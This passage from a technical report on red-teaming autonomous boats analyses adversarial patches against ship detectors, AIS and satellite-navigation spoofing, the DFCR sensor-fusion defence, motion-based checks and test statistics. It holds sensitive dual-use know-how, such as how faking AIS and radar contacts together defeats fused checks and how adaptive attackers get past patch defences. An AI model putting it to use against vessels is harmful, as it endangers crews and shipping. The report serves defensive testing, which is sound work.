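Keeping the boat hidden for long enough is even harder. The published rates are measured per image, but a collision requires the boat to stay hidden throughout an approach. Bauza is especially hard to attack this way because a single detection during a link outage puts it into loiter mode until the link returns. At 5 knots, a 200-metre approach takes about 4,700 frames. If a patch hid the boat in 99.9% of frames, and each frame were independent, the chance of hiding it in all of them would be under 1% (0.999^4,700 ≈ 0.009). The real chance would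 be higher because neighbouring frames look alike, but a patch that hides a boat in a quarter of still images may still be very unlikely to cause a collision.

This weakens the case for ranking patches as the leading threat to Bauza, but that conclusion depends on the response rule. If the owner changed the software to ignore brief detections, perhaps to reduce false alarms from waves, a patch would no longer need to be nearly perfect. For example, if the rule required the detector to report a boat in 30 frames in a row, an attacker could succeed by making it miss the boat once every half-second.

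### Defences inside the model

Developers can train a detector on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. This is adversarial training, and in its standard form it is another problem with two levels:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each training image *x* with correct label *y*, the inner step searches a set *Δ* of permitted changes for the change *δ* that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on those altered images. The choice of *Δ* determines what the model learns to withstand. If *Δ* contains only changes of up to 8 out of 255 at every pixel, training never includes a patch, which might change some pixels by 200. A developer worried about patches therefore has to include them in training.

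Walter and colleagues suggest using ImageNetPatch, a ready-made collection of adversarial patches, to avoid the work of designing new ones. It is a convenient starting point, but its patches were not designed for ships at sea, and a detector that resists them may still fail against a new patch.

Other defences look for the patch itself. Walter and colleagues describe several:

- **Ad-YOLO** adds "patch" to the classes that the detector recognises, so it can report a patch as well as the object that carries it.
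- **Segment and Complete** uses a second neural network to find the pixels that belong to a patch, and removes them before detection.
- **DetectorGuard** makes a separate, more robust estimate of where objects are. If this estimate indicates an object where the ordinary detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert.

All three date from 2023 or earlier, and the Plymouth team listed them without testing them on Bauza, which had no such defence. Boats can confuse any method that searches for strange patterns, because many carry signal flags, registration numbers and bright safety markings. False alarms also add up quickly on video. At 60 frames a second, a patch detector that was wrong on one frame in a thousand would raise between three and four false alarms a minute. If the software then erased the suspicious area, it might remove part of a real boat.

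Simpler methods clean every image before detection. JPEG compression takes little computing power and removes fine detail, including much of a faint perturbation, but a patch is bold enough to survive it. Walter and colleagues also mention reducing the colour in an image, which lowers accuracy somewhat, and hiding the model's gradients. Hiding gradients is a weak defence because an attacker can calculate them on a stand-in model and use them to build an attack that can transfer to the real one.

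Certified defences come with a mathematical guarantee. A typical one for classifiers states that no change smaller than a radius *r* can alter the answer:

f(x + δ) = f(x) whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ r

For patches, the guarantee instead has to assume a limit on the area that the attacker can change. DetectorGuard guarantees that it will either detect an object or raise an alert, whatever the patch's pattern, but only if it can certify the object and the patch is within the assumed size. The size limit is awkward at sea because a patch covers four times as many pixels each time its distance from the camera halves, so a certificate that holds at 200 metres may not hold at 50.

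There is little recent evidence from ships. Manasut and colleagues cite a 2025 defence by Ingle, Patil and Pawale that combines a model of normal images with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to identify and counter attacks. A 2025 study by Walter and colleagues is more directly relevant to Bauza. They compared JPEG compression and adversarial training with a system that also uses radar and AIS, and argue that defences inside a model often counter only one type of attack and may work only up to a certain strength of perturbation.

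A red team that tests any of these defences should design new patches with the defence switched on. Old patches will probably fail, but that shows only that the defence stops attackers who don't know about it. The team should also check what the vessel does after an alert. If Bauza loitered whenever it suspected a patch, an attacker could stop it by displaying an obvious one. The owner would lose little, since any ordinary boat can already stop Bauza when Bauza's link is down. But if a ferry that normally continues past other traffic responded the same way, an attacker would gain an easy way to stop it.

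## False sensor signals and checking one sensor against another

Adding radar and AIS to a camera lets an autonomous vessel check the camera's output, but it also gives an attacker more signals to falsify. Some of these attacks require no knowledge of any AI model. For example, software that trusts unauthenticated AIS messages will plot a ship at whatever position a false message gives.

### How false positions enter the system

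| What the attacker does | What a nearby vessel's software receives | What could contradict it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends an AIS message for a ship that does not exist | A phantom contact | Radar and camera, which find nothing there |
| Falsifies or switches off a real ship's AIS | A ship in the wrong place or with the wrong identity, or no AIS contact | Radar and camera, which still detect the ship |
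| Transmits counterfeit satellite-navigation signals | False positions for many real ships, and perhaps for the vessel itself | Radar, which measures range and bearing directly |
| Creates a false radar echo | A radar contact with no vessel behind it | Camera and AIS |

Counterfeit satellite signals can corrupt AIS even when nobody tampers with the AIS equipment. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) describes how this attack, called spoofing, works. A transmitter sends signals stronger than the real ones, and a ship's receiver uses them to compute a false position. The navigation system passes that position to the ship's AIS transponder, which broadcasts it to everyone nearby. Jamming instead drowns out the real signals, so the receiver loses its position. A crew or a program can notice a missing position more easily than a false one, because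 a spoofed receiver appears to work normally.

A false position also makes a vessel misjudge where nearby ships are. Suppose spoofing makes a USV's receiver place it 2 km north of its true position, while another ship 1 km to the east broadcasts its correct position over AIS. The USV's software compares the two positions and places the ship 1 km east and 2 km south, or about 2.2 km away. The USV's radar still shows the ship 1 km due east. The software now has two contacts for one ship, and if it preferred AIS to radar, it would try to avoid the wrong one.

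Radar is harder to spoof because it detects echoes of its own pulses. An attacker needs either a real object, such as a buoy, or a transmitter that imitates an echo. In their 2025 study of sensor fusion, Walter and colleagues base their defence on the assumption that radar spoofing is very difficult. But their AI gets its radar and AIS data from recordings of the display screens, so an intruder who can alter those images could add a radar contact without transmitting anything.

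### Spoofing incidents in 2025 and 2026

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah on 10 May 2025 and stayed there for more than five weeks. Before the grounding, its AIS positions made large jumps, including one to about 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). The day before the grounding, several vessels reported hours of GPS interference in the Red Sea to UK Maritime Trade Operations, as gCaptain noted.

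Several independent analysts attribute the grounding to spoofing, but the ship's operator had not publicly confirmed this when Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. (GNSS is the general term for satellite navigation systems such as GPS.) The AIS record is good evidence that the ship was broadcasting false positions, but weaker evidence about the cause of the grounding, because it doesn't show which information the crew was steering by.

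Raymaker and colleagues looked for the same kind of interference worldwide, using AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their software flagged a ship when its reported position was on land, implied a speed above 60 knots, or was more than 5 km from the position predicted from its earlier motion. They then looked for places where many unrelated ships showed these errors together, since a faulty transponder or a dishonest captain would affect only one ship. They found 31 hotspots, at least 22 of which had strong evidence of spoofing. One was in the Red Sea, where ships had made the same straight-line jumps in January 2025, months before MSC Antonia ran aground.

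This count is a lower bound, and it leaves out an important attack on autonomous vessels, a slow drift in the satellite position. Software can easily reject a jump of 80 km because no ship moves that fast, but a slow drift of 300 metres would pass all three tests and could put a vessel outside a dredged channel. The vessel could catch such a drift by comparing its satellite position with the coastline on its radar.

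Interference continued around the Strait of Hormuz during the 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran. Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, reported that jamming was targeting navigation systems on up to 1,000 ships a day. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) put traffic through the strait at about 30 transits a day in late September, so Harding's figure probably includes ships elsewhere in the Gulf.

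Shipping companies responded by retraining crews in traditional navigation. An EU naval mission had similarly suggested in MSCIO's *Weekly Report* (2025) that ships in the Red Sea consider non-electronic methods. A vessel with nobody aboard can't follow that advice, so its designers have to build an alternative into the software or leave the job to a remote operator.

The clearest recent example of a phantom contact is the Khat Shekan, supposedly an Iranian supertanker. It appeared on some ship-tracking platforms on 22 November 2026, and by the next day its signals suggested it had sailed past a US naval blockade. It had no record of earlier voyages and no IMO number, the identifier a ship keeps for its working life. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the tracking company MarineTraffic concluded the signals were AIS spoofing, and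 that analysts told Bloomberg the ship might not exist. A false position on a tracking website is only indirect evidence of what nearby ships received, because someone could have sent the data to the website without broadcasting it in the Strait of Hormuz.

In July 2026, The Maritime Executive's *Dark Transits of Hormuz and Spoofing Increase as Ships Avoid Omani Route* reported more "dark" passages, in which real ships sail with AIS switched off. In these waters, software could not safely treat an AIS message as proof that a ship was there, or the lack of a message as proof that no ship was there.

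These reports show that false positions are a routine hazard in some waters and are much better documented than adversarial patches or poisoned models. None of the reports involves an autonomous vessel or a false radar echo.

### Deciding that two contacts are the same ship

Before software can compare sensors, it has to match radar echoes to AIS messages. The two rarely agree exactly, because AIS reports arrive every two seconds to three minutes, depending on the vessel's type and speed, and radar becomes less accurate with distance.

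Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NavEYE*, describe a typical method in their system for autonomous vessels. The software compares latitude, longitude, speed and course, and divides each difference by the size of error that is normal for that measurement:

D = √[(Δlat/σ_lat)² + (Δlon/σ_lon)² + (Δspeed/σ_speed)² + (Δcourse/σ_course)²]

Here *Δ* is the difference between the AIS and radar values, and *σ* is the normal error. A small *D* means the two contacts could easily be the same ship. For example, suppose the positions differ by 80 metres north–south and 60 metres east–west, with a normal error of 40 metres in each direction. Suppose also that the speeds and courses each differ by one normal error. Then *D* is √(4 + 2.25 + 1 + 1), or about 2.9. If the developers allow matches up to 3, the software can pair the contacts. When several pairings are possible, it chooses the set with the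 lowest total.

If the limit is too low, the software splits a single real ship into separate contacts, but if it is too high, an attacker can attach a false AIS identity to another object's echo.

NavEYE is designed to keep an accurate track when a sensor drops out. If a ship appears only on AIS or only on radar, the system passes on that sensor's track unchanged. This helps it track small boats that have no AIS, but it would also let through a fake tanker that appears only on AIS. Sensor fusion therefore protects against false signals only if the software also has a rule for what to do when the sensors disagree.

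### The DFCR method

Walter and colleagues propose such a rule in their Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR) method. Three YOLOv8 detectors look for contacts in the camera picture, the radar display and the AIS display, and give each one a confidence score. The system then makes three checks:

- **Other sensors:** Does another sensor report the same object?
- **Position:** Do the reported positions agree? The software uses a 3 × 3 matrix to convert a point on the radar display into a point in the camera picture. The conversion is imprecise, so the software allows a margin around each point.
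- **Size:** Does the ship's length and width in its AIS message fit the size of the radar echo? A trained classifier labels each match as plausible or anomalous.

Each check raises or lowers the score by a fixed step:

C⁽ᵏ⁾ = min(max(C⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + δ⁽ᵏ⁾s⁽ᵏ⁾, 0), 1)

*C*⁽⁰⁾ is the detector's original score, and *C*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the score after check *k*. The developer chooses the step *δ*⁽ᵏ⁾. *s*⁽ᵏ⁾ is +1 if the contact passes and −1 if it fails. The "max" and "min" clamp the score between 0 and 1.

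Suppose a false AIS message reports a tanker, and the detector gives the contact a score of 0.60. Each failed check subtracts 0.3, so the score falls to 0.30 when no other sensor finds the tanker, and then to 0 when there is no position to match. The failed size check would lower it to −0.30, but clamping keeps it at 0.

Now consider a real kayak that the camera detects with the same score. It carries no AIS, and its radar echo is too weak to detect. It fails the same three checks as the phantom tanker and also ends at 0. The table follows both contacts and three others, counting a check that the software can't make as a failure:

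| Contact | Other sensors | Position | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phantom tanker on AIS only | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Real kayak, camera only | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Real kayak, camera and radar | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| False AIS tanker placed over a real buoy | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Real fishing boat on all three sensors, with matching size | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the kayak's echo comes and goes with the waves, its score could jump between 0 and 0.70. The system that Walter and colleagues tested only displays these scores, so a remote operator could still see the kayak and recognise it. But if navigation software dropped every contact below 0.3, the vessel would sometimes treat the kayak's position as empty water.

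Developers could add a third outcome, *s* = 0, for a check that doesn't apply. The kayak would then keep its score of 0.60. Walter and colleagues write that their system looks for matching contacts "when appropriate", so it may already make exceptions for small craft. The published formula, however, has only passes and failures. But an exception would help an attacker, who could create a phantom kayak instead of a phantom tanker.

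The size check is meant to stop the buoy attack in the table. With equal steps, the false tanker fails the check but still finishes with a higher score than it started with. The penalty for a size mismatch would have to be more than 0.7 to bring the score below 0.3. Walter and colleagues allow larger penalties for more suspicious behaviour, so the problem is the choice of steps, not the idea.

There are also two versions of the calculation. One clamps the score after every check, as in the table, and the other clamps it only at the end, which gives the false tanker a final score of 0.90 instead of 0.70. Anyone who implements the method should choose one version and set the penalties to suit it.

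### What the experiments measured

Walter and colleagues tested DFCR on images that Bauza collected at sea between 2022 and 2024. They measured squared loss, the average of (*y* − *C*)², where *y* is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one, and *C* is the contact's score. A false contact with a score of 0.7 has a loss of 0.49, while one with a score of 0 has no loss.

| Test | Detector alone | With DFCR | Other defences |
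| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real contacts, no attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | Not tested |
| Patch that creates a false camera contact | 0.254 | 0 | Adversarial training: 0.199 |
| Perturbation that creates false AIS and radar contacts | 0.499 | 0.323 | JPEG compression: 0.195; added noise: 0.499 |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0 | Not tested |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | Not tested |
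| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | Not tested |

All of these attacks created phantoms and none hid a real boat, so the patch result doesn't show that DFCR would have found the vessel that a patch hid in the team's earlier work.

In the patch test, the attackers knew the camera model's parameters and attacked only that model. The phantom had no radar echo or AIS message, and DFCR reduced its score to 0 every time. The formula would give the same result for almost any contact that only the camera detects, including the kayak. The test confirms that the rule works as designed but doesn't measure how well it separates phantoms from real small boats.

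In the test without an attack, DFCR reduced the loss by about 30% across 300 scenes, so real contacts generally gained confidence. Their scores also varied more, with the standard deviation rising from 0.17 to 0.24. This would happen if boats detected by several sensors gained a lot of confidence while boats detected by only one gained none or lost some. Walter and colleagues don't report separate results for small craft without AIS, and an owner would need those results before letting the score influence steering.

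DFCR did less well against perturbations. Over 100 scenes, it cut the loss by 35%, while ordinary JPEG compression cut it by 61%. DFCR lowered the average phantom score from 0.69 to 0.54, still well above the usual threshold of 0.3, and compression lowered it to 0.33.

The attack probably got past DFCR because it created false AIS and radar contacts together. The system combines all three displays into one image before analysing them, so an intruder who can alter that image can make the sensors appear to agree. A second sensor is most useful when an attacker has to corrupt it separately. A red team should therefore trace each sensor's data from the antenna or lens to the model and look for points where the paths join.

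Walter and colleagues raise reasonable objections to JPEG compression. It gave less consistent results, does not protect against false AIS messages, and may erase distant boats along with the perturbation. Other researchers have also designed perturbations that survive it. But the team did not measure how many distant boats compression erased, and an owner could use both compression and DFCR. They suggest combining DFCR with existing defences, although they did not test a combination.

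The results for phantom AIS and radar contacts depend heavily on how many there are. DFCR rejected a single phantom completely, but the loss fell by only 20% with three phantoms and 29% with five. The average phantom still scored 0.69 in the test with three and 0.64 in the test with five.

Walter and colleagues attribute the improvement between three and five phantoms to the extra information available for checking, but that doesn't explain the much larger drop in performance between one and three. A likely reason is that a lone phantom has nothing to match, while a false AIS contact and a false radar echo can confirm each other if they are close together. An attacker who placed them deliberately might reduce performance further. The paper's headline figure of "up to 100%" protection against spoofing applies only to the single phantom.

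The checks slow image processing, but not enough to matter at low speed. DFCR took an average of 0.28 seconds to process an image, compared with 0.10 seconds for the detectors alone. At 5 knots, a boat travels about 70 centimetres in 0.28 seconds. Walter and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could overload the system by filling the display with contacts.

They also did not test poisoning, but they argue that DFCR could help if a poisoned camera model mistook a buoy for a tanker, because the radar echo would be too small for a tanker. This is plausible for a backdoor that creates or mislabels a contact, but the argument does not cover one that hides a boat.

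### Why radar exposes a hidden boat but not a disguised one

When radar reports an object and the camera doesn't, either the radar contact is false or the camera has missed a real object. DFCR lowers the score of the unmatched contact, which helps against false contacts, while a *radar presence check* raises an alarm to help catch boats hidden from the camera.

If someone uses a patch to hide a fishing boat from a USV's camera and the boat has no AIS, the only remaining evidence is its radar echo. The DFCR formula would lower a lone echo's starting score of 0.60 to 0, and it also lowered the phantom tanker's score to 0. With a presence check, the same echo would alert the operator or stop the USV.

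Suppose a ship's camera misses 10% of boats and its radar misses 20%, independently of each other. A ship that stops when either sensor detects a boat misses 2% of boats (0.1 × 0.2), while a ship that stops only when both detect one misses 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). If an attacker hides a boat from the camera completely, the first ship misses it 20% of the time and the second misses it every time.

To avoid collisions, it is safer to treat a contact that only one sensor reports as real until something rules it out. However, waves, rain and phantom AIS messages will then stop the vessel more often. A designer can reduce these stops by trusting some sensors more than others. For example, the vessel could slow down for a lone radar echo but only alert the operator to a lone AIS message.

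A presence check doesn't help against disguise. In Reifschneider's port scenario, the shore camera detects a USV disguised as a fishing boat and labels it "fishing boat", and the radar picks up an echo in the same place. The check raises no alarm because both sensors detect a boat there. The camera gets the boat's type wrong, but radar doesn't measure type.

Such a disguise matters little to a vessel that only has to avoid collisions, but it is a serious problem for a port or a naval vessel that must decide whether an approaching boat is a threat.

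### Checking a boat's type against its motion

Reifschneider proposes checking whether the boat moves like the type of vessel it appears to be. An attacker can change a boat's appearance without changing how fast it approaches, and radar can measure the approach independently of the camera. One check uses the boat's speed, and another uses its *closing rate*, which is how quickly it nears the protected site. A recreational boat may pass a port quickly, but it seldom heads straight for a berth at that speed.

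Reifschneider set the limits using a week of AIS data from the US coast in June 2023, so that about 5% of harmless approaches would exceed them. Vessel types with enough data got their own limits. No public recordings of USV attacks exist, so he took real approaches by harmless boats and replaced the last part of each with a simulated run at the site.

The closing-rate check flagged 94% to 95% of attackers that were disguised as recreational boats and began a direct run within 4 nautical miles at 15 to 20 knots. The speed check flagged about 12%, because many harmless recreational boats travel that fast. When the run began 6 or 12 nautical miles away, the closing-rate check flagged at least 97% and left 15 to 21 minutes of warning. More complicated statistical models did worse on the same runs.

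False alarms are the main practical difficulty. Reifschneider raised an alarm whenever either check failed, which flagged 4.9% of harmless approaches overall and 12.3% of those by recreational boats. At that rate, a port with 200 harmless recreational approaches a day would get about 25 false alarms daily. If hostile boats are rare, nearly every alarm will be false, and staff may start to ignore the alarms. Reifschneider therefore recommends using the checks to decide which boats deserve a closer look, not to trigger weapons.

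The camera's label contributed little to detection. When Reifschneider used the same closing-rate limit for every type of vessel, detection of the disguised recreational boats fell by only three to five percentage points. Most of the protection came from the closing-rate measurement, which an attack on the camera can't change.

Approaches other than a direct run can get past both checks with little or no warning, but they generally take longer, which gives the defenders more time to notice the boat by other means.

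The detection rates come from simulated attacks and could differ for real ones. The tests used AIS tracks in place of radar tracks, so they included none of radar's false echoes or lost contacts. The data also lacked small boats that don't carry AIS, which may be the hardest to tell apart from a disguised attacker. Reifschneider also assumed that the software had already matched every camera detection to the correct radar track. The checks would need new limits on a moving vessel, because the vessel's own speed adds to the closing rate of every boat ahead.

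## Testing a deployed vessel: measurement, reporting and retesting

The Plymouth team's flag made a poisoned detector fail at sea, but nobody published the number of attempts, so we don't know how often the attack works. To measure this, a red team has to define failure in advance, run the same approach with and without the attack, and repeat both often enough to estimate a rate.

### Counting only the failures that the attack caused

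The clean baseline is how well the system performs in the same conditions without the attack. Suppose a team photographs 40 boats in strong glare. The detector misses 10 of them before anyone adds a patch and 16 afterwards, including the original 10. Dividing 16 by 40 suggests that the patch works 40% of the time. But the glare had already hidden 10 boats, so the patch hid only 6 of the other 30, or 20%. The attack success rate is therefore:

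boats detected without the attack but missed with it ÷ boats detected without the attack

With photographs, the team can add the patch digitally and keep everything else identical. At sea, the light and waves change between approaches, so the detector may miss a boat the second time for reasons unrelated to the patch. Repeating the approach without the patch shows how often this happens. If the detector misses 3 of 30 boats that it found on an earlier approach without the patch, then the patch probably didn't cause all the misses in a test where 6 of 30 boats go undetected. Another run with a blank panel of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from covering part of the boat.

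A yes-or-no result also omits how much the patch reduces detection distance. For example, a detector might first report a boat at 180 metres without the patch but at 60 metres with it. A USV that needs 40 metres to stop could still avoid a collision, but it would have lost two-thirds of its warning distance. A team that recorded only "detected" would miss this loss, and a heavier or faster vessel might not be able to stop within 60 metres.

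Testers should count false alarms separately from missed boats, during ordinary running as well as during attacks, because a detector that reports boats everywhere will never miss one. The owner should set the alarm thresholds before the attack tests start. Reifschneider did not adjust his thresholds after seeing the simulated attacks.

To measure the effect on the vessel's course, the team should log the software's commands, the vessel's track and its closest distance to the other boat. If the team also reports the average warning time, it should count a missed attacker as zero minutes, as Reifschneider did. Otherwise a defence that catches only the easiest attackers could have an excellent average.

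### How much a small test can show

In Reifschneider's test with full access to the smaller detector, a patch hid 6 of 33 craft, or 18%. Another 33 images would probably have given a different percentage. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate (6/33), *n* is the number of attempts (33), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives an interval of about 9% to 34% for how often the patch could work. The larger detector's result, 8 of 35, has an interval of about 12% to 39%, so the test can't establish which detector is harder to fool.

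None of the 420 attempts to make a detector relabel a hostile craft succeeded. If the attempts were independent and the true success rate was *q*, the chance of 420 failures in a row would be (1 − *q*)⁴²⁰. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.7%, so on that assumption a higher rate would probably have produced at least one success.

But the attempts reused about 35 images, roughly 12 times each. If one view of a boat is hard to relabel, it will probably be hard in all 12 attempts. If every attempt on an image had the same outcome, there would be only about 35 independent results, and the upper bound would rise to about 8%. The real bound is somewhere between the two bounds, and calculating it requires knowing how closely the attempts on each image are related. Both bounds apply only to the kind of patch Reifschneider used, so they don't cover a better-designed one. He doesn't treat the zero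 as proof that relabelling is impossible.

He dealt with the same problem in his motion checks by counting source voyages instead of tracks. One check flagged all nine simulated attackers disguised as sailing boats, but their tracks came from five real voyages. With a sample size of five, the lower end of the interval for the detection rate is 57%. Treating the nine tracks as independent would have raised it to 70%.

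The sensible unit of measurement at sea is usually one approach, because the thousands of video frames it produces show the same boat in the same light. Ten approaches on one afternoon still share the same weather and lens condition, so a team would learn more by spreading them over several days.

Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, a team needs 299 independent attempts without a success. At 15 minutes per approach, testing one attack under one set of conditions would take about 75 hours at sea.

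### Where to run the tests

A team can save most of that sea time by trying attacks elsewhere first. The four main options compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Realism | Cost per attempt | Danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | The vessel can react to other boats, but its motion, the light and the water are approximations | Very low once the simulator exists | None |
| Recorded data | Real boats, light and sensor faults, but the scene can't change in response to the vessel | Low once someone has collected and labelled it | None |
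| Stand-in boat | Real sea and a real camera, though camera height and handling may differ | High | Moderate |
| Full sea trial | The actual vessel, sensors and crew procedures | Highest | Highest, especially near other traffic |

Some tests combine methods. Reifschneider, for example, added simulated attacks to recorded voyages. Because his simulated boats changed speed instantly and never weaved, he recommends using the results to choose which conditions to test more realistically. He does not present them as an estimate of how often a port would detect a real attack.

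Patches show why the later stages are necessary. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that succeeded digitally were far less successful in physical settings. Defences can also perform differently against printed patches. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed people with 30 printed patches at distances of up to 9 metres. The patches became less effective with distance. PAD, one of the best defences on digital images, did worse than many others on the photographs because it tended to mistake people for patches and erase them. A similar mistake at sea would erase a boat from the camera image.

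Before each move to a more realistic test, the team should write down the result it expects. If tests on recorded images suggest that a patch will hide a boat until it is 50 metres away, but the stand-in boat detects it at 150, the patch is weaker than expected and the recordings may be a poor guide to real conditions. The team can then save the full vessel for the few attacks that still worked in the earlier stages, and for measurements that require it, such as how far it travels after a stop command.

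### Searching for collisions with a simulated ferry

Simulation is particularly useful when nobody knows which situation will cause a failure. In adaptive stress testing, a program learns by trial and error how to make a simulated system fail. In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel applied this method to the collision-avoidance software of milliAmpere2, a small electric ferry. The ferry carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim, Norway, during a three-week trial in 2022, but they tested an earlier version of its navigation system.

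The program steers the other boats and adds errors to the positions that the ferry's software receives. It learns from a reward *R*:

- *R* is a large positive number if there is a collision.
- *R* is −*d* if the run ends without one, where *d* is the distance by which the boats missed.
- At every other step, *R* is log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the boat movements and position errors that the program chose.

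The second rule guides the program towards near misses. The third penalises unlikely behaviour, so a boat that hits the ferry while holding its course scores higher than one that swerves wildly.

At first, the program mostly found ways to ram the ferry while it was stationary, which is not really a fault in the ferry's software. Vatle and colleagues therefore changed the definition of failure to count a collision only if the ferry was moving. They also counted it as a collision when the ferry entered a zone extending 32.5 metres ahead of the other boat and 22.5 metres in the other directions. The zone allows for the size of both vessels plus a safety margin, so some "collisions" would have been near misses.

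With one fast-moving boat, the program caused 4,035 failures in 50,000 runs (8.1%) when it could control only the simulator's random numbers. It caused 4,493 (9.0%) when it could also read the simulator's internal state and set the disturbances directly. A tester who knows little about the simulator's internals can therefore find almost as many failures.

These percentages are not collision rates for the ferry in service, because the program was searching for collisions and improved as it went. The huge sample would make the statistical intervals around them very narrow, but it would not correct for this. The other boats also often behaved irrationally. In one case, a boat heading west turned south towards the ferry seven seconds before impact. The ferry's software updated its picture of other boats only every four seconds, during which that boat could travel about 18 metres, and the ferry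 could avoid a collision only by changing speed along a fixed path.

Engineers can still act on that example, for instance by making updates faster. Vatle and colleagues conclude that the results increase confidence in the ferry's behaviour. That seems generous, because they don't report fixing the failures and running the search again. They also note that their search could not find one fault, in which a stationary object blocks the route and the ferry waits indefinitely.

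The simulation had no camera images, so it did not test an object detector. A red team could connect the two kinds of test by measuring how long a patch hides a boat from the detector, then removing the boat from the traffic data given to the simulated ferry for the same length of time. The search would show in which traffic situations the missing data leads to a collision.

### Rain, glare and other natural failures

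Weather can hide boats without anyone attacking the detector. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*, measured this with 25 kinds of simulated image damage, called corruptions, including rain, fog, sun glare and water drops on the lens. They applied each at five levels of severity to three collections of ship images. Their main measure is the share of a detector's clean performance that survives corruption *c*:

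retained performance = (1/5) Σₛ mAP50(s, c) ÷ mAP50(clean) × 100%

Here *s* is the severity level, and mAP50 is the detection score that Manasut and colleagues used. Three results for YOLOv8, the design behind Bauza's detector, show why a team should test combinations:

| Corruption | Smallest YOLOv8: retained performance | Largest YOLOv8: retained performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drops on the lens | 98.3% | 99.3% |
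| Poor contrast | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Both together | 40.5% | 52.4% |

Drops alone barely affected the smallest model, but when Wang and colleagues added drops to poor contrast, its loss rose from 43.0% to 59.5%. Testing each condition separately would have missed this effect.

The smallest and largest models both scored 99.3% on clean images, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference between them. On the test hardware, the largest model processed about 56 images a second, compared with 153 for the smallest, and would fall just short of Bauza's 60 frames a second.

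The corruptions are artificial, and Wang and colleagues call for studies of how well they predict failures in real conditions. Simulated sun glare reduced the smallest model's performance by only 4.5%, while the Plymouth team found that the sun's position was a key influence at sea. These findings may be compatible, because the simulation adds a bright spot near the boat, while real low sun also changes reflections, shadows and the whole picture's exposure.

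Natural failures and attacks need different statistics. An average over many typical foggy scenes is a reasonable guide to performance in fog, because fog does not depend on which boats are hardest to detect and does not change after the owner installs a fix. An attacker can test a hundred patterns and use only the most effective one at sea, so the result for that pattern matters more than the average of all hundred. Natural failures also tend to affect the whole picture, which may warn a remote operator that the camera is unreliable, whereas a patch can hide a single boat on a clear day.

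Attacks can combine with natural image corruption. An attacker who has read the benchmark might wait for a dull, wet afternoon, when the detector's score for the boat is already low. Adaptive stress testing falls between corruption tests and adversarial tests, since it searches for the worst case but favours likely events. For a red team, the corruption results are mainly useful for deciding which conditions to include in the clean baseline.

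### Retesting with an attacker who knows the defence

After an owner installs a defence, the retest needs an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and designs a new attack to get past it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues showed how difficult it is to do this kind of testing properly. They examined 13 published defences, most for image classifiers, and got past all of them.

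The designers of almost all of these 13 defences had already tested them with adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it enough to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues instead read each paper and its code, worked out which component mattered most, and attacked that. Their attacks were usually simpler than the ones the designers had tried. One defence replaced a standard part of the network to make its gradients useless to an attacker, but an attack can sometimes work from the model's scores alone. No single method defeated all 13 defences, and the team concluded that this kind of test cannot be fully automated.

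Zheng and colleagues compared 11 newer patch defences, including the three that the Plymouth team listed for possible use on Bauza (Ad-YOLO, Segment and Complete, and DetectorGuard). The images mostly showed people, so the scores may not carry over to boats. Against ordinary hiding patches, Segment and Complete raised the average detection score from 31% to 61%, but attackers who designed patches with that defence in mind bypassed it easily.

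PAD held up much better against adaptive attackers, partly because it uses a complex model that is hard to calculate gradients through. That advantage might be temporary, since the 2020 study shows that a different kind of attack can sometimes get around this difficulty. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, long enough for a boat at 5 knots to travel 77 metres.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the defence that located patches most accurately did not leave attackers with the lowest success rate. An owner should therefore ask how often the detector still finds the boat, and treat the accuracy of a patch alarm as a secondary measure.

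Patch size also matters. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes a test of a defence called FNC. The protected detector scored above 60% against patches designed without knowledge of FNC, even when they were 1.5 times their usual width. But it did no better than an undefended detector against patches of that larger size designed to defeat FNC.

Some defences do survive this kind of testing, at least at first. *AdROD* (2026) describes a defence for self-driving cars that generates several different detectors, so one patch has to fool all of them. It remained robust as the simulated attackers learned more about it. When an attacker also tried to make the detectors agree with one another to avoid suspicion, this interfered with hiding the object. The result is encouraging, but the designers ran the test themselves, as most of the designers in the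 2020 study had. An outside team with the code and several weeks might find an approach they missed.

In an adaptive retest of a vessel, the red team gets the defence's design, enough time to build new attacks, and permission to attack the defence's weakest part. A retest of DFCR, the Plymouth team's sensor-checking method, would pair false AIS contacts with false radar contacts. The report should state how long the team tried, because two days without a successful attack is much weaker evidence that the defence works than two months without one.

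### What to record about each finding

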